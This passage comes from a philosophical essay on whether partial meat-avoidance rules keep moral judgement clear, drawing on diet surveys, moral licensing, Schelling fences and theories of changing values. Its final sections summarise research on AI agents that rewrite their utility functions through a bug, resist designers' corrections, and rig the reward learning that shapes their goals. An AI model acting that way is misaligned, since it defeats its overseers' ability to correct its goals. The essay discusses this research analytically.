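| What the clouding depends on | s | Partial rule | Full abstention |
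|---|---|---|---|
| The suffering behind her meals | 0.8 | 8.6 | 2 |
| The number of meals with meat | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| How much she would mind giving up the rest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Having any stake at all | 0 | −1 | 2 |

In the last row she has followed the rule with no benefit, because eating beef alone gives her enough reason to misjudge animals. People usually treat conflicts of interest the same way. A judge who sold nine tenths of her shares in a company would still have to step aside from its case. But the rule for judges has to be simple enough for outsiders to check, so it doesn't prove that a small holding distorts a verdict as much as a large one.

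The third row seems to me the most worrying for someone like Kwa. People who deceive themselves about meat presumably do so because they want to keep eating it. A rule that is easy to follow because it gives up something the person hardly wanted may leave most of that motive in place. By this reasoning, the ease of giving up chicken is a reason to expect that doing so will make moral judgement little clearer.

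She may not know which row is right. Suppose there is a probability p that any stake clouds her judgement completely, and that otherwise the partial rule provides half the clarity. The expected value of s is then 0.5 × (1 − p), so the partial rule is better than nothing if p is below 5/6, and better than full abstention if p is below 1/2. She should rule out a compromise that requires little sacrifice only if she is fairly sure that small stakes do as much damage as large ones.

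People who commit to full abstention may also fail to keep to it. *When vegetarians eat meat* (2022) describes vegetarianism as partly an identity, which people can keep while eating some meat. In a 2002 American poll cited in *A comparison of attitudes toward meat and animals among strict and semi-vegetarians* (Rothgerber, 2014), 60% of self-described vegetarians had eaten red meat, poultry or seafood in the previous 24 hours. If our woman has a one in five chance of going to all the trouble of full abstention but getting no clarity because she keeps lapsing, its expected value falls to 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4. That is worse than doing nothing, so the partial rule only has to pass 1/12.

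If Kwa's nutritional problems would make the burden of a vegan diet greater than 12, he should not adopt one for the sake of clarity, whatever s is. Avoiding chicken is almost no burden to him, so he gains if it gives him any positive share of the clarity. On these numbers, his rule is a mistake only if it makes his judgement worse.

### What people who give up some meat think of animals

Rothgerber surveyed 214 self-described vegetarians, most of them recruited through an American vegetarian organisation. Of these, 59 said they ate some kind of meat or fish, usually fish, and usually reluctantly. They did not differ significantly from the 155 strict vegetarians in how much emotion they saw in animals. But the thought of eating meat nauseated 62% of the strict vegetarians, compared with 42% of the others.

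The result about emotions is weaker evidence than it sounds that semi-vegetarians and strict vegetarians hold the same view. On all six measures, semi-vegetarians on average agreed slightly less that animals have emotions like ours, and a group of 59 is too small to rule out a modest difference. Part of the gap also came from people's motives, since 63% of the strict vegetarians avoided meat mainly for ethical reasons, compared with 29% of the semi-vegetarians.

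Rothgerber also compared these averages with those of omnivores in an earlier study by Bilewicz and colleagues, which allows a very rough estimate of s. Participants in both studies rated how far emotions such as nostalgia and regret are unique to humans, on a scale where 7 means only humans have them. Omnivores averaged 5.58, semi-vegetarians 4.66 and strict vegetarians 4.15. If the difference between omnivores and strict vegetarians is the whole improvement available, the semi-vegetarians had achieved 64% of it. The same calculation for the emotions people saw in pigs gives 57%, and both figures are far above a quarter.

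I wouldn't put much weight on them. The omnivores came from a different sample, and nobody was assigned a diet, so people who already saw more emotion in animals may have given up more meat. The calculation also assumes that strict vegetarians are closer to the truth. These semi-vegetarians had also gone much further than Kwa. None ate beef, pork or chicken readily, and only 16 ate any meat other than fish. Those 16 saw secondary emotions such as regret as somewhat more uniquely human than the fish-eaters did, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

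Pescatarians, who give up meat but still eat fish, are a closer example of people following a rule that is narrow in scope. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2019), in *How proximal are pescatarians to vegetarians?*, asked 104 American pescatarians and 135 vegetarians whether fish can feel pain. The pescatarians averaged 3.99 on a five-point scale and the vegetarians 4.26. The pescatarians also agreed slightly more with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." These differences could arise because people think less of the animals they still eat, or because people who doubt that fish feel pain see no reason to stop eating them.

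Either way the gap is small, and an average of 3.99 means that most pescatarians leaned towards thinking that fish feel pain. The two groups disagreed far more about nutrition. Pescatarians rated the healthfulness of fish at 5.64 out of 7, while vegetarians rated it at 3.55. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama suspect that motivated reasoning exaggerates this difference. If so, people who want to keep eating fish may find it easier to believe that they need fish than that fish feel nothing. Kwa's reasons for eating beef are also nutritional. They may be good reasons, but he should probably check them with a dietitian who has no stake in what he eats.

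In a second study, 41% of 251 pescatarians said that fish was not a kind of meat, and these people were twice as likely as the others to call themselves vegetarian. People who redefine an exception in this way can regard a partial commitment as complete, and are no longer aware that they are making an exception.

Conscientious omnivores eat meat or fish only when it meets certain ethical standards, such as a decent life for the animal. Faunalytics' *Underlying Differences Between Conscientious Omnivores and Vegetarians in the Evaluation of Meat*, a summary for animal advocates, reports another survey by Rothgerber, of nearly two hundred conscientious omnivores, vegetarians and vegans. The omnivores rated animals less favourably and meat more favourably than the others did. They also found it more acceptable to kill animals for food, but that difference disappeared once Rothgerber took their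 attitudes to animals and meat into account. The survey could not show whether the attitudes led to the diet or the diet to the attitudes.

These omnivores also have to judge whether each purchase meets their standards, and they want it to. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama cite a finding by Rothgerber that such omnivores keep to their diets less strictly than vegetarians do. Vinding reports that around 58% of Americans believe the animals they eat are treated well, though over 99% of the country's farm animals live on factory farms. Most of those people must be wrong about most of their meat. Kwa's rule has an advantage here, because he can tell whether something is chicken without trusting his own judgement about how the animal lived.

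### Vegetarians who eat cheese

The best evidence for partial commitments comes from an experiment on vegetarians who still ate dairy, summarised in Faunalytics' *Vegetarians Choose Change Over Justification For Dairy*. Researchers randomly assigned 378 American vegetarians to read either three factual statements about dairy's harm to the environment, animals and human health, or nothing. The statements made people uncomfortable, but those who read them were less inclined than the others to call dairy natural or necessary, credited cows with more mental abilities, and were more willing to cut down on dairy.

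Meat eaters in the earlier experiments had done the opposite, rating an animal's mind lower after reading that the animal would be slaughtered. The researchers think identity explains the difference. The vegetarians had just answered questions about why they avoided meat. They had already rejected the usual excuses for eating it, so they may have found it harder to use those excuses for cheese. If this is right, a partial commitment can keep a person open to evidence about what the commitment doesn't cover.

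Nobody gave the same statements to meat eaters, so the comparison with them is rough. The vegetarians may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and intending to eat less cheese is easy. Still, their stake in dairy did not stop them from taking in unwelcome facts about cows, which is hard to explain if having any stake clouds judgement completely.

Vegetarians do make excuses when asked to explain themselves. For *The cheese paradox*, Docherty and Jasper (2023) interviewed 12 vegetarians in their twenties. All had ethical concerns about the egg and dairy industries, and some described the treatment of cows in harsh terms. They still ate the products, citing their own benefit, social pressure and even what felt like an addiction to cheese. They also felt worse about drinking milk than about eating cheese, though making cheese takes a lot of milk. Docherty and Jasper disclose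 that they are vegans, and a reader who eats cheese might describe the interviews more kindly. But feeling worse about milk than about cheese looks like a small distortion in people who otherwise saw the problem clearly.

Another excuse depends on the partial commitment itself. In *Beyond Natural, Normal, Necessary, Nice*, Kunze, Bovenkerk and Fischer (2026) used focus groups to study how people cope with conflicting feelings about dairy, and identified a strategy they call "neglectable". People who use it regard dairy as less harmful than meat, or as too widespread to avoid. Anyone who has given up the worst thing first can think the same way about what remains. Kwa could say, probably correctly, that beef involves much less suffering than chicken for the same amount of food, but he would be wrong to infer that the suffering behind the beef is too small to think about.

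### Whether a good deed earns a bad one

A partial rule could do harm through what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed because they feel entitled to. A man who skips chicken all week might order a larger steak on Saturday, or feel that he has done his share of thinking about animals.

The idea became popular because of many small experiments. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies with 7,397 participants found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. It also found that studies with smaller effects were more likely to go unpublished, so the true average is probably lower. Bryant and Hancox point out in *Licence to Kill?* (2022) that other researchers have failed to repeat some of the original findings, including one that people who bought environmentally friendly products became more dishonest.

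Bryant and Hancox looked for licensing in decisions about meat. In their first study, 166 British meat eaters read about the environmental harm of meat. Half of them could then sign a petition for one meat-free day a week in public catering, and everybody could pledge to go a week without meat. If signing the petition made people feel they had done enough, signers should have been less willing to pledge than people who never saw it. Signers were about as willing as that group, and much more willing than people who had refused to sign.

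That comparison doesn't rule out licensing. People who sign such a petition are probably keener to eat less meat to begin with, so they should pledge more often than an average group. Licensing could have held them back and left the two groups equal. In the second study, of 435 people, signers pledged more often than the control group, but the difference largely disappeared once Bryant and Hancox controlled for how attached people were to meat. They concluded that people's existing attitudes probably explained most of the consistency between the two decisions.

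The second study also allows a cleaner test, because it randomly assigned people to see either the petition or the pledge first. Those who saw the petition first were slightly less likely to pledge, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Only a little over half of the participants signed, so this comparison would understate any effect on signers by nearly half. A large licensing effect seems unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

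Kwa has to keep to his rule at every meal, so his commitment is closer to a diet than to signing a petition, which takes a few seconds. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Carrico, Raimi and colleagues (2018) asked people to eat less red meat, for either environmental or health reasons, and later gave them a chance to donate money. People with environmental reasons donated about as often as the control group, while people with health reasons were less likely to donate. Reducing meat for the environment raised people's concern for it, though, and more concerned people were more likely to donate.

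Bryant and Hancox count this as some evidence for consistency, but the results are mixed. The fall in donations is hard to call moral licensing, because eating less beef for one's heart is not obviously a good deed that would make people feel entitled to give less. Perhaps thinking about their health made people more concerned with themselves. The rise in concern is the finding relevant to clarity, since it suggests that a limited change in what people eat can make the reason for the change matter more to them.

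How a person thinks about a rule may matter more than how much the rule covers. Bryant and Hancox describe a review by Mullen and Monin, who found that people tend to act consistently when they think about the values behind a good deed, but tend to feel entitled to behave worse afterwards when they think about what it achieved. Bryant and Hancox also cite a study in which people thinking about outcomes were less likely to pay to offset their carbon emissions after seeing an offer of organic food.

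This is awkward for consequentialists, who choose rules by what they achieve. Kwa chose to avoid chicken and eggs because they involve the most suffering for their quantity, and a person who has calculated that he has removed 80% of the problem could easily feel finished. But Kwa also said that his rule gave him some sense of the clarity he was missing. Someone who uses a partial rule to remind himself of what it leaves out seems less likely to think that following it meets his whole obligation. According to Faunalytics' *Why Do Vegetarians Continue Eating Cheese And Dairy?*, some of the vegetarians interviewed about cheese instead defended their diet by pointing to the progress they had already made.

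### Gandhi and the pills

A rule that works when a person adopts it may still weaken over time. The blogger Scott Alexander describes how this could happen in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Then he hears about a milder pill, which lowers his reluctance to kill by 1%. He takes it, because with 99% of his reluctance he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity. He might sensibly decide to take five of these pills for $5 million and stop at 95%.

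But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he minds killing a little less. Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most 5% more murderous. So 95%-Gandhi is content to go down to 90%, and 90%-Gandhi to 85%. If each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance, then after a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left. The final version would have horrified the original Gandhi, even though every version along the way approved of the next five pills.

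The original Gandhi has to fix the line while he still wants it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. 95%-Gandhi will wish the line were at 90%, but by then he will lose his possessions if he moves it.

Whether he should take the first pill depends on how likely the line is to hold. Suppose each $1 million does one unit of good, and sliding all the way down would be a net loss of 95 units. If the line holds with probability p, the expected value of taking the first pill is 5p − 95(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 95%. If he would keep his oath only nine times out of ten, he should refuse the first pill.

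Alexander argues that some lines hold better than others because they stand out. He calls these Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who used the idea to explain how people settle on the same choice without discussing it. His example is a computer game he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight ten more minutes seem harmless, so if he compares stopping then with stopping at 12:10, he will always choose 12:10. But nothing distinguishes 12:10 from 12:20, so if he plays past midnight he has no good reason to expect to stop before morning. Once he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or playing all night, he turns the computer off.

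"No meat" is a natural line in this sense, and "no chicken" is a fairly good one. "Some eggs" is a bad one, since a person who has eaten four this week can always ask what difference a fifth would make. Jess thought it would be easier to be a vegan than to be someone who doesn't eat eggs, partly for this kind of reason. Paul Christiano, commenting on Jess's post, asked why anyone should treat milk and eggs alike, when cutting out eggs seemed easy and milk involved much less suffering. Another commenter warned that it would be a shame to end up eating eggs because one didn't want to give up cheese. The most natural line may be too demanding for a person to keep, in which case a less natural one that she does keep would serve her better.

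The same problem arises with laws. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) argues that the risk of one law leading to a worse one depends on whether later voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw a line between them, not just on whether they could. The first law may itself change their attitudes. Similarly, a person deciding what to eat may be able to state exactly why beef is acceptable and chicken is not, and still have no idea whether she will find the distinction convincing in five years.

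### Two replies to the fence

One commenter on Alexander's post suggested that Gandhi should treat the whole slope as a single choice. He can foresee that 95%-Gandhi will accept the same bargain he did, so deciding to take one pill is in effect deciding to take them all. People say something similar about alcoholics, that they can't have just one drink. Another commenter agreed about the result but thought the simpler explanation was that becoming 95%-Gandhi *causes* him to become 90%-Gandhi.

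On either explanation, the reply is correct if Gandhi has no line. He should then refuse the first pill for the same reason that a sophisticated chooser refuses an addictive drug. But a line can work if his friend really will destroy his possessions, because Gandhi will then stop after five pills. The reply still gives him a good reason to make the arrangement before taking any pills, and to be suspicious of a line he has moved before.

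The other, more basic reply came from a commenter on *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a later post about when to use such lines. The commenter objected that a fence reinforces the position a person's current values support, "not the current values themselves". If those values change anyway, the fence makes the person act against the new ones without restoring the old ones.

For Gandhi this may not matter much, because the point of his fence is to stop him from killing people. It matters a great deal to someone who adopts a rule to keep his moral judgement clear. A man might avoid chicken for ten years but stop caring about hens after three. His rule would still spare hens, but it would no longer help him judge a charity that works for them. He might even take the fact that he still avoids chicken as proof that he still cares.

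Someone in the same discussion replied that keeping to a rule does strengthen the values behind it, because people acquire virtues through repeated action. The critic agreed that this probably happens, but thought the conflict between what a person wants and what the rule requires usually had a larger effect. Aristotle could have agreed with both, since he thought that practice builds character but that someone who abstains resentfully is not yet temperate. So the man with the chicken rule could ask himself from time to time whether he still minds what happens to hens, since he could keep the rule even after he had stopped caring.

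### Going up the slope and coming down it

Gandhi starts with all of his reluctance and sells it off, whereas Kwa was already eating meat and gave some of it up. If Kwa's rule fails, he will go back to eating chicken and be roughly where he was before, so a rule that holds only half the time could still be worth having. A committed vegan who begins to allow herself exceptions is in Gandhi's position and has much more to lose if her rule fails.

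Partial commitments may also lead people to make further ones. If eating animals makes people slightly more comfortable with eating more of them, then giving some up might make people slightly less comfortable with eating the rest. The vegetarians who read about dairy stated intentions that fit this pattern. *Two Birds, One Stone* gives examples from environmental research, such as a charge on plastic bags that increased people's support for other waste policies. But it also describes cases in which one good habit made people less willing to take up another, so one change doesn't reliably lead to the next. Kwa reported no sign of such a progression when he wrote.

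### Mayerfeld's strict principles and Kwa's cheap rule

In the passage Vinding quotes, Jamie Mayerfeld concludes that we would want a person to feel strongly inhibited from breaking sound principles, because such inhibitions can "insulate agents from the effect of biased calculations". For example, someone who feels unable to eat animals doesn't have to decide, while hungry, whether a particular animal matters.

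*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* reports a similar argument by the business writer Clayton Christensen. Two members of his graduating class had ended up in prison, and he thought people go wrong, especially in moral matters, when they consider only the harm of doing something once, because cheating once weakens their resolve not to cheat again.

Both arguments concern how firmly a person keeps a rule, and have little bearing on how much the rule should cover. "Never eat chicken" can be as strict as "never eat animals". Kwa could keep the chicken rule without exception, and would have nothing to calculate at a dinner party. If Mayerfeld is right about inhibitions, they should protect Kwa's judgement about chickens fairly well.

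Mayerfeld's worry about biased calculations applies more strongly to Kwa's initial choice of the rule. Kwa was still eating all the foods in question when he decided which were worth giving up. His calculation may have been sound, since it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. But the result was convenient, because he could give up the foods it ruled out with almost no sacrifice. If the calculation was biased, a strict rule would then keep him from reconsidering the result. Kwa admits that his policy was rather arbitrary, which helps a little because it gives him less reason to defend it.

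Mayerfeld's approach also has a drawback. An inhibition strong enough to withstand bad arguments will also withstand good ones. Kwa said that giving himself a disgust response to meat would be bad for his impact overall, and that he would remove one if he had it. That is reasonable for a man who would struggle to eat well without meat. One commenter on the post about fences proposed a compromise, which was to decide what would justify breaking a rule when choosing it. For example, Kwa might allow himself chicken if a doctor told him he needed it, but not because a dish looked good.

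A rule that spares the most suffering makes sense for the animals' sake. If he mainly wanted to keep his moral judgement clear, though, he would probably choose the food he would most dislike giving up, since that is where he has the strongest motive to be wrong. He might go without beef for a month, if his health allowed it, and see whether his view of cows changed.

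## Changing one's own values directly, and by whose standard to judge the change

A month without beef might indirectly change how Thomas Kwa sees cows, but he also considered changing a feeling directly. In a comment on JackM's post, he wrote that he would be at least vegetarian if eating meat viscerally disgusted him, as it might have if he had grown up vegetarian. But he didn't want the disgust, and would have removed it if he had it, because he thought it would reduce the good he did.

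Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change of its own values, feelings or way of deciding. People do work on their feelings, though nobody can switch disgust on and off. A medical student makes herself watch operations until blood stops bothering her, and a new vegan watches films of slaughterhouses so that bacon will stop smelling good. They judge the change beforehand by the feelings they already have and afterwards by the feelings it gave them, so the two verdicts may differ.

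### Suffering, disgust and dulling

Kwa distinguished between the suffering behind a food, the disgust it arouses and its effect on moral judgement, which don't always go together. For example, a supermarket chicken breast involves a great deal of suffering but disgusts hardly anyone who buys it. A stew made from a deer killed by a car would disgust many people, although eating it makes no animal suffer.

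Another commenter, SamLima, found human blood and most of what surgeons handle viscerally repulsive, but thought such repulsion was of little use in convincing others. Surgery is a good example because it saves lives even though it is disgusting to watch.

Kwa said the same about JackM's story. If the idea of eating humans disgusted him, he wouldn't necessarily endorse the disgust. A reply in the same discussion said that eating human flesh that took ten hours of suffering to produce seemed morally about the same as eating the flesh of willing, well-treated humans and also buying clothes that took ten hours of slave labour. The story involves both a taboo and suffering, and on this view the disgust comes from the taboo. This is a fair criticism of treating disgust as evidence, though some of JackM's readers probably reacted to the suffering too.

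Disgust at meat is also an imprecise guide to what matters about it. The disgust would be as strong whether the beef came from a contented cow or a miserable one, and it might extend to meat grown from cells without killing anything.

Kwa's refusal to acquire disgust also fits with his willingness to remove it. Someone who would refuse both to acquire a feeling and to lose it may just be attached to whatever he feels now. Michael St Jules came close to this position, but he had a reason. He was already vegan except for bivalves, such as mussels, and found this little inconvenience, so he had little to gain by going back. He thought the switch was less clearly worthwhile for someone who still had to make it.

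### Whether disgust can go without taking sympathy with it

Zachary Brown came to find meat viscerally disgusting after he became vegan. He thought the disgust was "probably inseparable" from the sympathy for animals that motivates him. If he is right, Kwa could not remove one and keep the other. St Jules had a different reason for keeping his discomfort. Guilt and shame had done more than other feelings to make him change his life in big ways.

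Brown was describing himself, and other people seem to differ. In Rothgerber's survey, the thought of eating meat nauseated far fewer semi-vegetarians than strict vegetarians, although the two groups saw nearly the same amount of emotion in animals. This suggests that concern for animals doesn't depend on nausea, though seeing emotion in an animal isn't the same as sympathising with it. Many people are also disgusted by liver without feeling any sympathy for the calf.

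But Kwa can't be sure in his own case, and a mistake would be hard to notice. If removing his disgust also removed some of his sympathy, he would have less of the feeling that might have helped him recognize the loss, and he would probably report that the change had gone well.

### Expecting to be glad

People often decide by imagining how they will feel later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is a good way to decide. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. That reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way about having a baby now. She would love the child and be glad she had it, and yet she should wait.

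Harman thinks it would be reasonable for the girl, once she is a mother, to prefer that her child exists because she loves that particular child, even if she recognises that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. But at fourteen she has no child to love, so she can't use that later preference to justify getting pregnant now.

Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should already prefer something if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts. The girl meets these conditions but still should not prefer to conceive now.

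The choice itself produces the gladness, which Harman accepts is a problem, but she doesn't think this fully explains the mistake. If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so she can't use her gladness to decide whether to wait. People who will be glad either way often conclude that both options are reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen still isn't. In a note, Harman considers a rule against justifying a choice by a fact that depends on making it. She suggests that the rule may miss some cases, where someone would prefer the worse option afterwards whichever they chose. That preference would be a bad guide even though it didn't depend on the choice.

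Comparing how glad one would be of each outcome doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. But Mary would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of a prudent decision not to have one, because people feel love more strongly than prudence.

In Harman's example closest to a change of diet, someone who likes her tendency to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She expects that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would then value these traits. Harman doesn't think this expectation is a good reason to join. Similarly, a meat eater who expects to be glad that he became vegan doesn't yet have a good reason to become vegan.

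The meat eater may still have some evidence. In the case of the paper, Harman would be glad because working really was the better choice, so her gladness indicated what she should do. The meat eater's expected gladness counts in favour of the change if it would come from noticing something true about hens that he now misses, but not if it would come from new friends or attachment to the person he had become.

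### Trusting one's later opinion

Harman modelled her principle about desires on an older one about beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known version in 1984 and called it Reflection. It is a rule about how confident a person should be today if she supposes that she will have a certain confidence tomorrow:

P(claim, given that my later probability for it is n) = n

A woman is 40% sure that a hen's pain matters as much as a dog's. She expects to spend a year without meat, and thinks she is equally likely to end it 50% sure or 90% sure. Under Reflection, she should already be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% sure. If she knows she will become more confident whatever happens, it is odd to wait until then to raise her confidence.

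A bookmaker could also take money from her. At 40% confidence, she should think 40p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. The bookmaker buys such a ticket from her today for 40p. In a year he sells it back to her for 50p or 90p, which she will then think is fair. She loses at least 10p whether or not hens matter as much as dogs.

David Christensen objected in 1991 with the case of a person who knows that someone will give her a drug tomorrow that will make her 99% sure she can fly. Under Reflection she should be 99% sure today, which is absurd. The bookmaker could exploit her in this case too, but she should prevent this by leaving her purse with a friend rather than by changing her belief today. So her being exploitable doesn't show that her present belief is wrong.

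Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the examples used as objections resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Forgetting causes a similar problem. A woman who ate eggs this morning and is sure of it shouldn't become unsure because she will have forgotten in a year. The usual remedy is to apply the principle only when a person expects to respond well to good evidence and to lose none of what she knows.

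With that restriction, the woman can't use the principle to decide whether to trust her view after a year without meat. She would first have to know whether the year is more like reading a good book about hens or more like taking the drug. She can at least separate changes in her beliefs from changes in her preferences. Harman points out that beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so a better-informed later self can be an authority on them. What a person may reasonably prefer can change with whom she loves. The woman therefore has some reason to defer to her later self if she expects to learn that hens anticipate pain, but much less if she only expects to grow fond of hens.

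### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of planning fails for some choices. An experience may teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, and may also change what she values. Having a child can do both. Before such an experience, she can't work out how good it would be for her, and even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to judge it by her values from before or after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* treats it as an open question whether choosing such an experience can be rational.

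A year as a vegan is a milder change than having a child, and people can reverse it. But before Brown stopped eating meat, he found it hard to know how much it had dulled him, so the difficulty may be partly the same.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes several people who face Paul's problem of which values to use. One of them, Cheragh, has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will think the book falls short, so she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She will regret either choice, even though writing the book would make her a better judge of books. Likewise, a donor who becomes a better judge of charities may be ashamed of her earlier gifts, but her shame doesn't show that becoming a better judge was a mistake.

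Giang values seriousness in everything and can't understand people who joke with their friends. But he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he knows his preferences will drift towards hers if they spend more time together. Unlike Kwa, who doesn't want to be disgusted by meat, Giang already wants the change. A person's present values can include a view about which values to have, so judging a change by one's present values doesn't always mean rejecting it.

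Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as something like a committee. The present self decides on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of how much each values an outcome. Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this in *Nudging for changing selves* with someone deciding whether to adopt a child.

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of a parent's life |
|---|---|---|
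| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |

He should stay child-free by his present values. But suppose he gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his later self one quarter. Adopting is then worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38. If he stays child-free, his values don't change and that life is still worth 12, so he should adopt.

The same method can rule out a choice that a person wants now and would be glad of later. Suppose he now values a parent's life at 128 and a child-free one at 120, but adopting would reduce these values to 12 and 8. He would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, but both lives would seem much less worthwhile to him afterwards. Adopting is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so he should stay child-free. This seems right, but a rule based only on whether he would approve at both times would favour adopting.

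The result depends heavily on how strongly each self feels. In the first example, adoption comes out ahead as long as the later self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight, because 128 is so large. By the same arithmetic, Kwa should take a pill that would make him adore steak, if he would adore it enough.

Pettigrew allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent. His example is someone who now finds eating meat abhorrent and so ignores a past self who valued it. But the present self decides what is abhorrent, so a meat eater who thought veganism monstrous could also ignore the vegan he might become.

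The method is also better suited to parenthood than to Kwa's problem. Pettigrew is asking whether adopting would be good for the parent, so it makes sense to take account of everything that person will care about. But the method averages only the wishes of the person's own selves, so it doesn't directly count the interests of hens. If a woman now thinks that hens feel pain and will later deny it, averaging the wishes of her present and future selves won't tell her which self is right. For beliefs about the facts, Pettigrew uses only the person's present probabilities, without averaging.

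### Artificial agents that can rewrite their goals

Computer scientists have asked a similar question about artificial agents, partly because a program might be able to edit its own code. They describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores each course of events. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected total score, usually giving later scores less weight. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can choose both an action and a new utility function at every step.

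In their example, the designers give an agent a text interface and score it for winning at chess. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score of 1. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Way of acting it expects to follow | What it does |
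|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future | Rewrites its goal so that anything satisfies it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Has no preference either way, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have after any changes | Makes only harmless changes |

If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. A hedonistic agent can get all 10 by using the bug, however badly it plays afterwards. A realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change. That is a bad result by its present utility function, so it leaves the bug alone.

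*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a proof that a self-modifying agent would keep its utility function, but that agent modified itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition and proved that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every change it makes leaves it acting just as well by its original goal. So an agent reliably keeps its values only if it foresees how a change would affect its later actions and judges the result by its present values.

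People can make the same mistakes. A man who gets rid of his guilt about eating meat only because he will feel better without it chooses as the hedonistic agent does. One who takes up a habit without considering that it might change him resembles the ignorant agent. Gandhi resembled the realistic agent when he refused the pill that would have made him a murderer, and so did Kwa when he judged future disgust by the good he now wants to do.

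### When keeping one's values is a mistake

A realistic agent protects bad values as firmly as good ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers specify the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they build the agent to adjust its utility function as it learns, it will have a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. In the same way, a man who gives hens no weight would refuse to become someone who cares about them, because by his present values he would then waste money on hens.

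He can escape this only if he also wants something else, such as to give animals whatever weight they really deserve. Then he can believe that hens deserve none and still accept that he might be wrong. Learning that they deserve more would help him get what he already wants, which is close to the situation in Good's theorem, where free evidence is always worth having. The realistic agent's rule now favours clearer judgement, as long as he measures the change by his aim of being right and not by his current opinion of hens.

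Kwa seems to be in this position. He cares about his impact, which depends on what actually matters rather than what he thinks matters. He can reject disgust because it wouldn't make him more accurate, and still welcome a change that would.

*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* takes another approach to agents that resist correction, using Pettigrew's weighted average so that an agent evaluates actions partly by utility functions it might have later. This could make an agent more willing to accept new goals, but if the later goals get enough weight, the chess agent's bug becomes attractive again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that playing honestly is worth 6 by the agent's present function, while playing carelessly after the change is worth 1 by the present function and 10 by the new one. If w is the weight of the new function, using the bug is worth 1 + 9w, which exceeds 6 when w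 is above 5/9. An agent that gave its present function at least half the weight would leave the bug alone here, but it might not if honest play were worth only 4.

### How an agent can rig what it learns to value

A person who hopes to learn what matters may also influence what he learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this can happen to an artificial agent that pursues its goals while still learning what they are. The paper describes the agent's goals by a reward function, which here plays the same role as a utility function.

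In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child will score 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
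|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None: either parent reveals the same answer |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the matter if they disagree |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the child knows it | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

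Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the world already determines which goal is right, or how probable each goal is, and the agent's actions can only help it find out. It is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the goal it should expect to end up with on average. For example, in the second row of the table, the child expects an even mixture of banking and medicine whichever parent it asks. All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

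Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss determines whether it plays white or black, and it gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and tries to lose.

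With riggable learning, an agent may even accept a result that is worse by every goal it could have. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career it adopts. The child still asks her, because it would score 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor if it asked the father.

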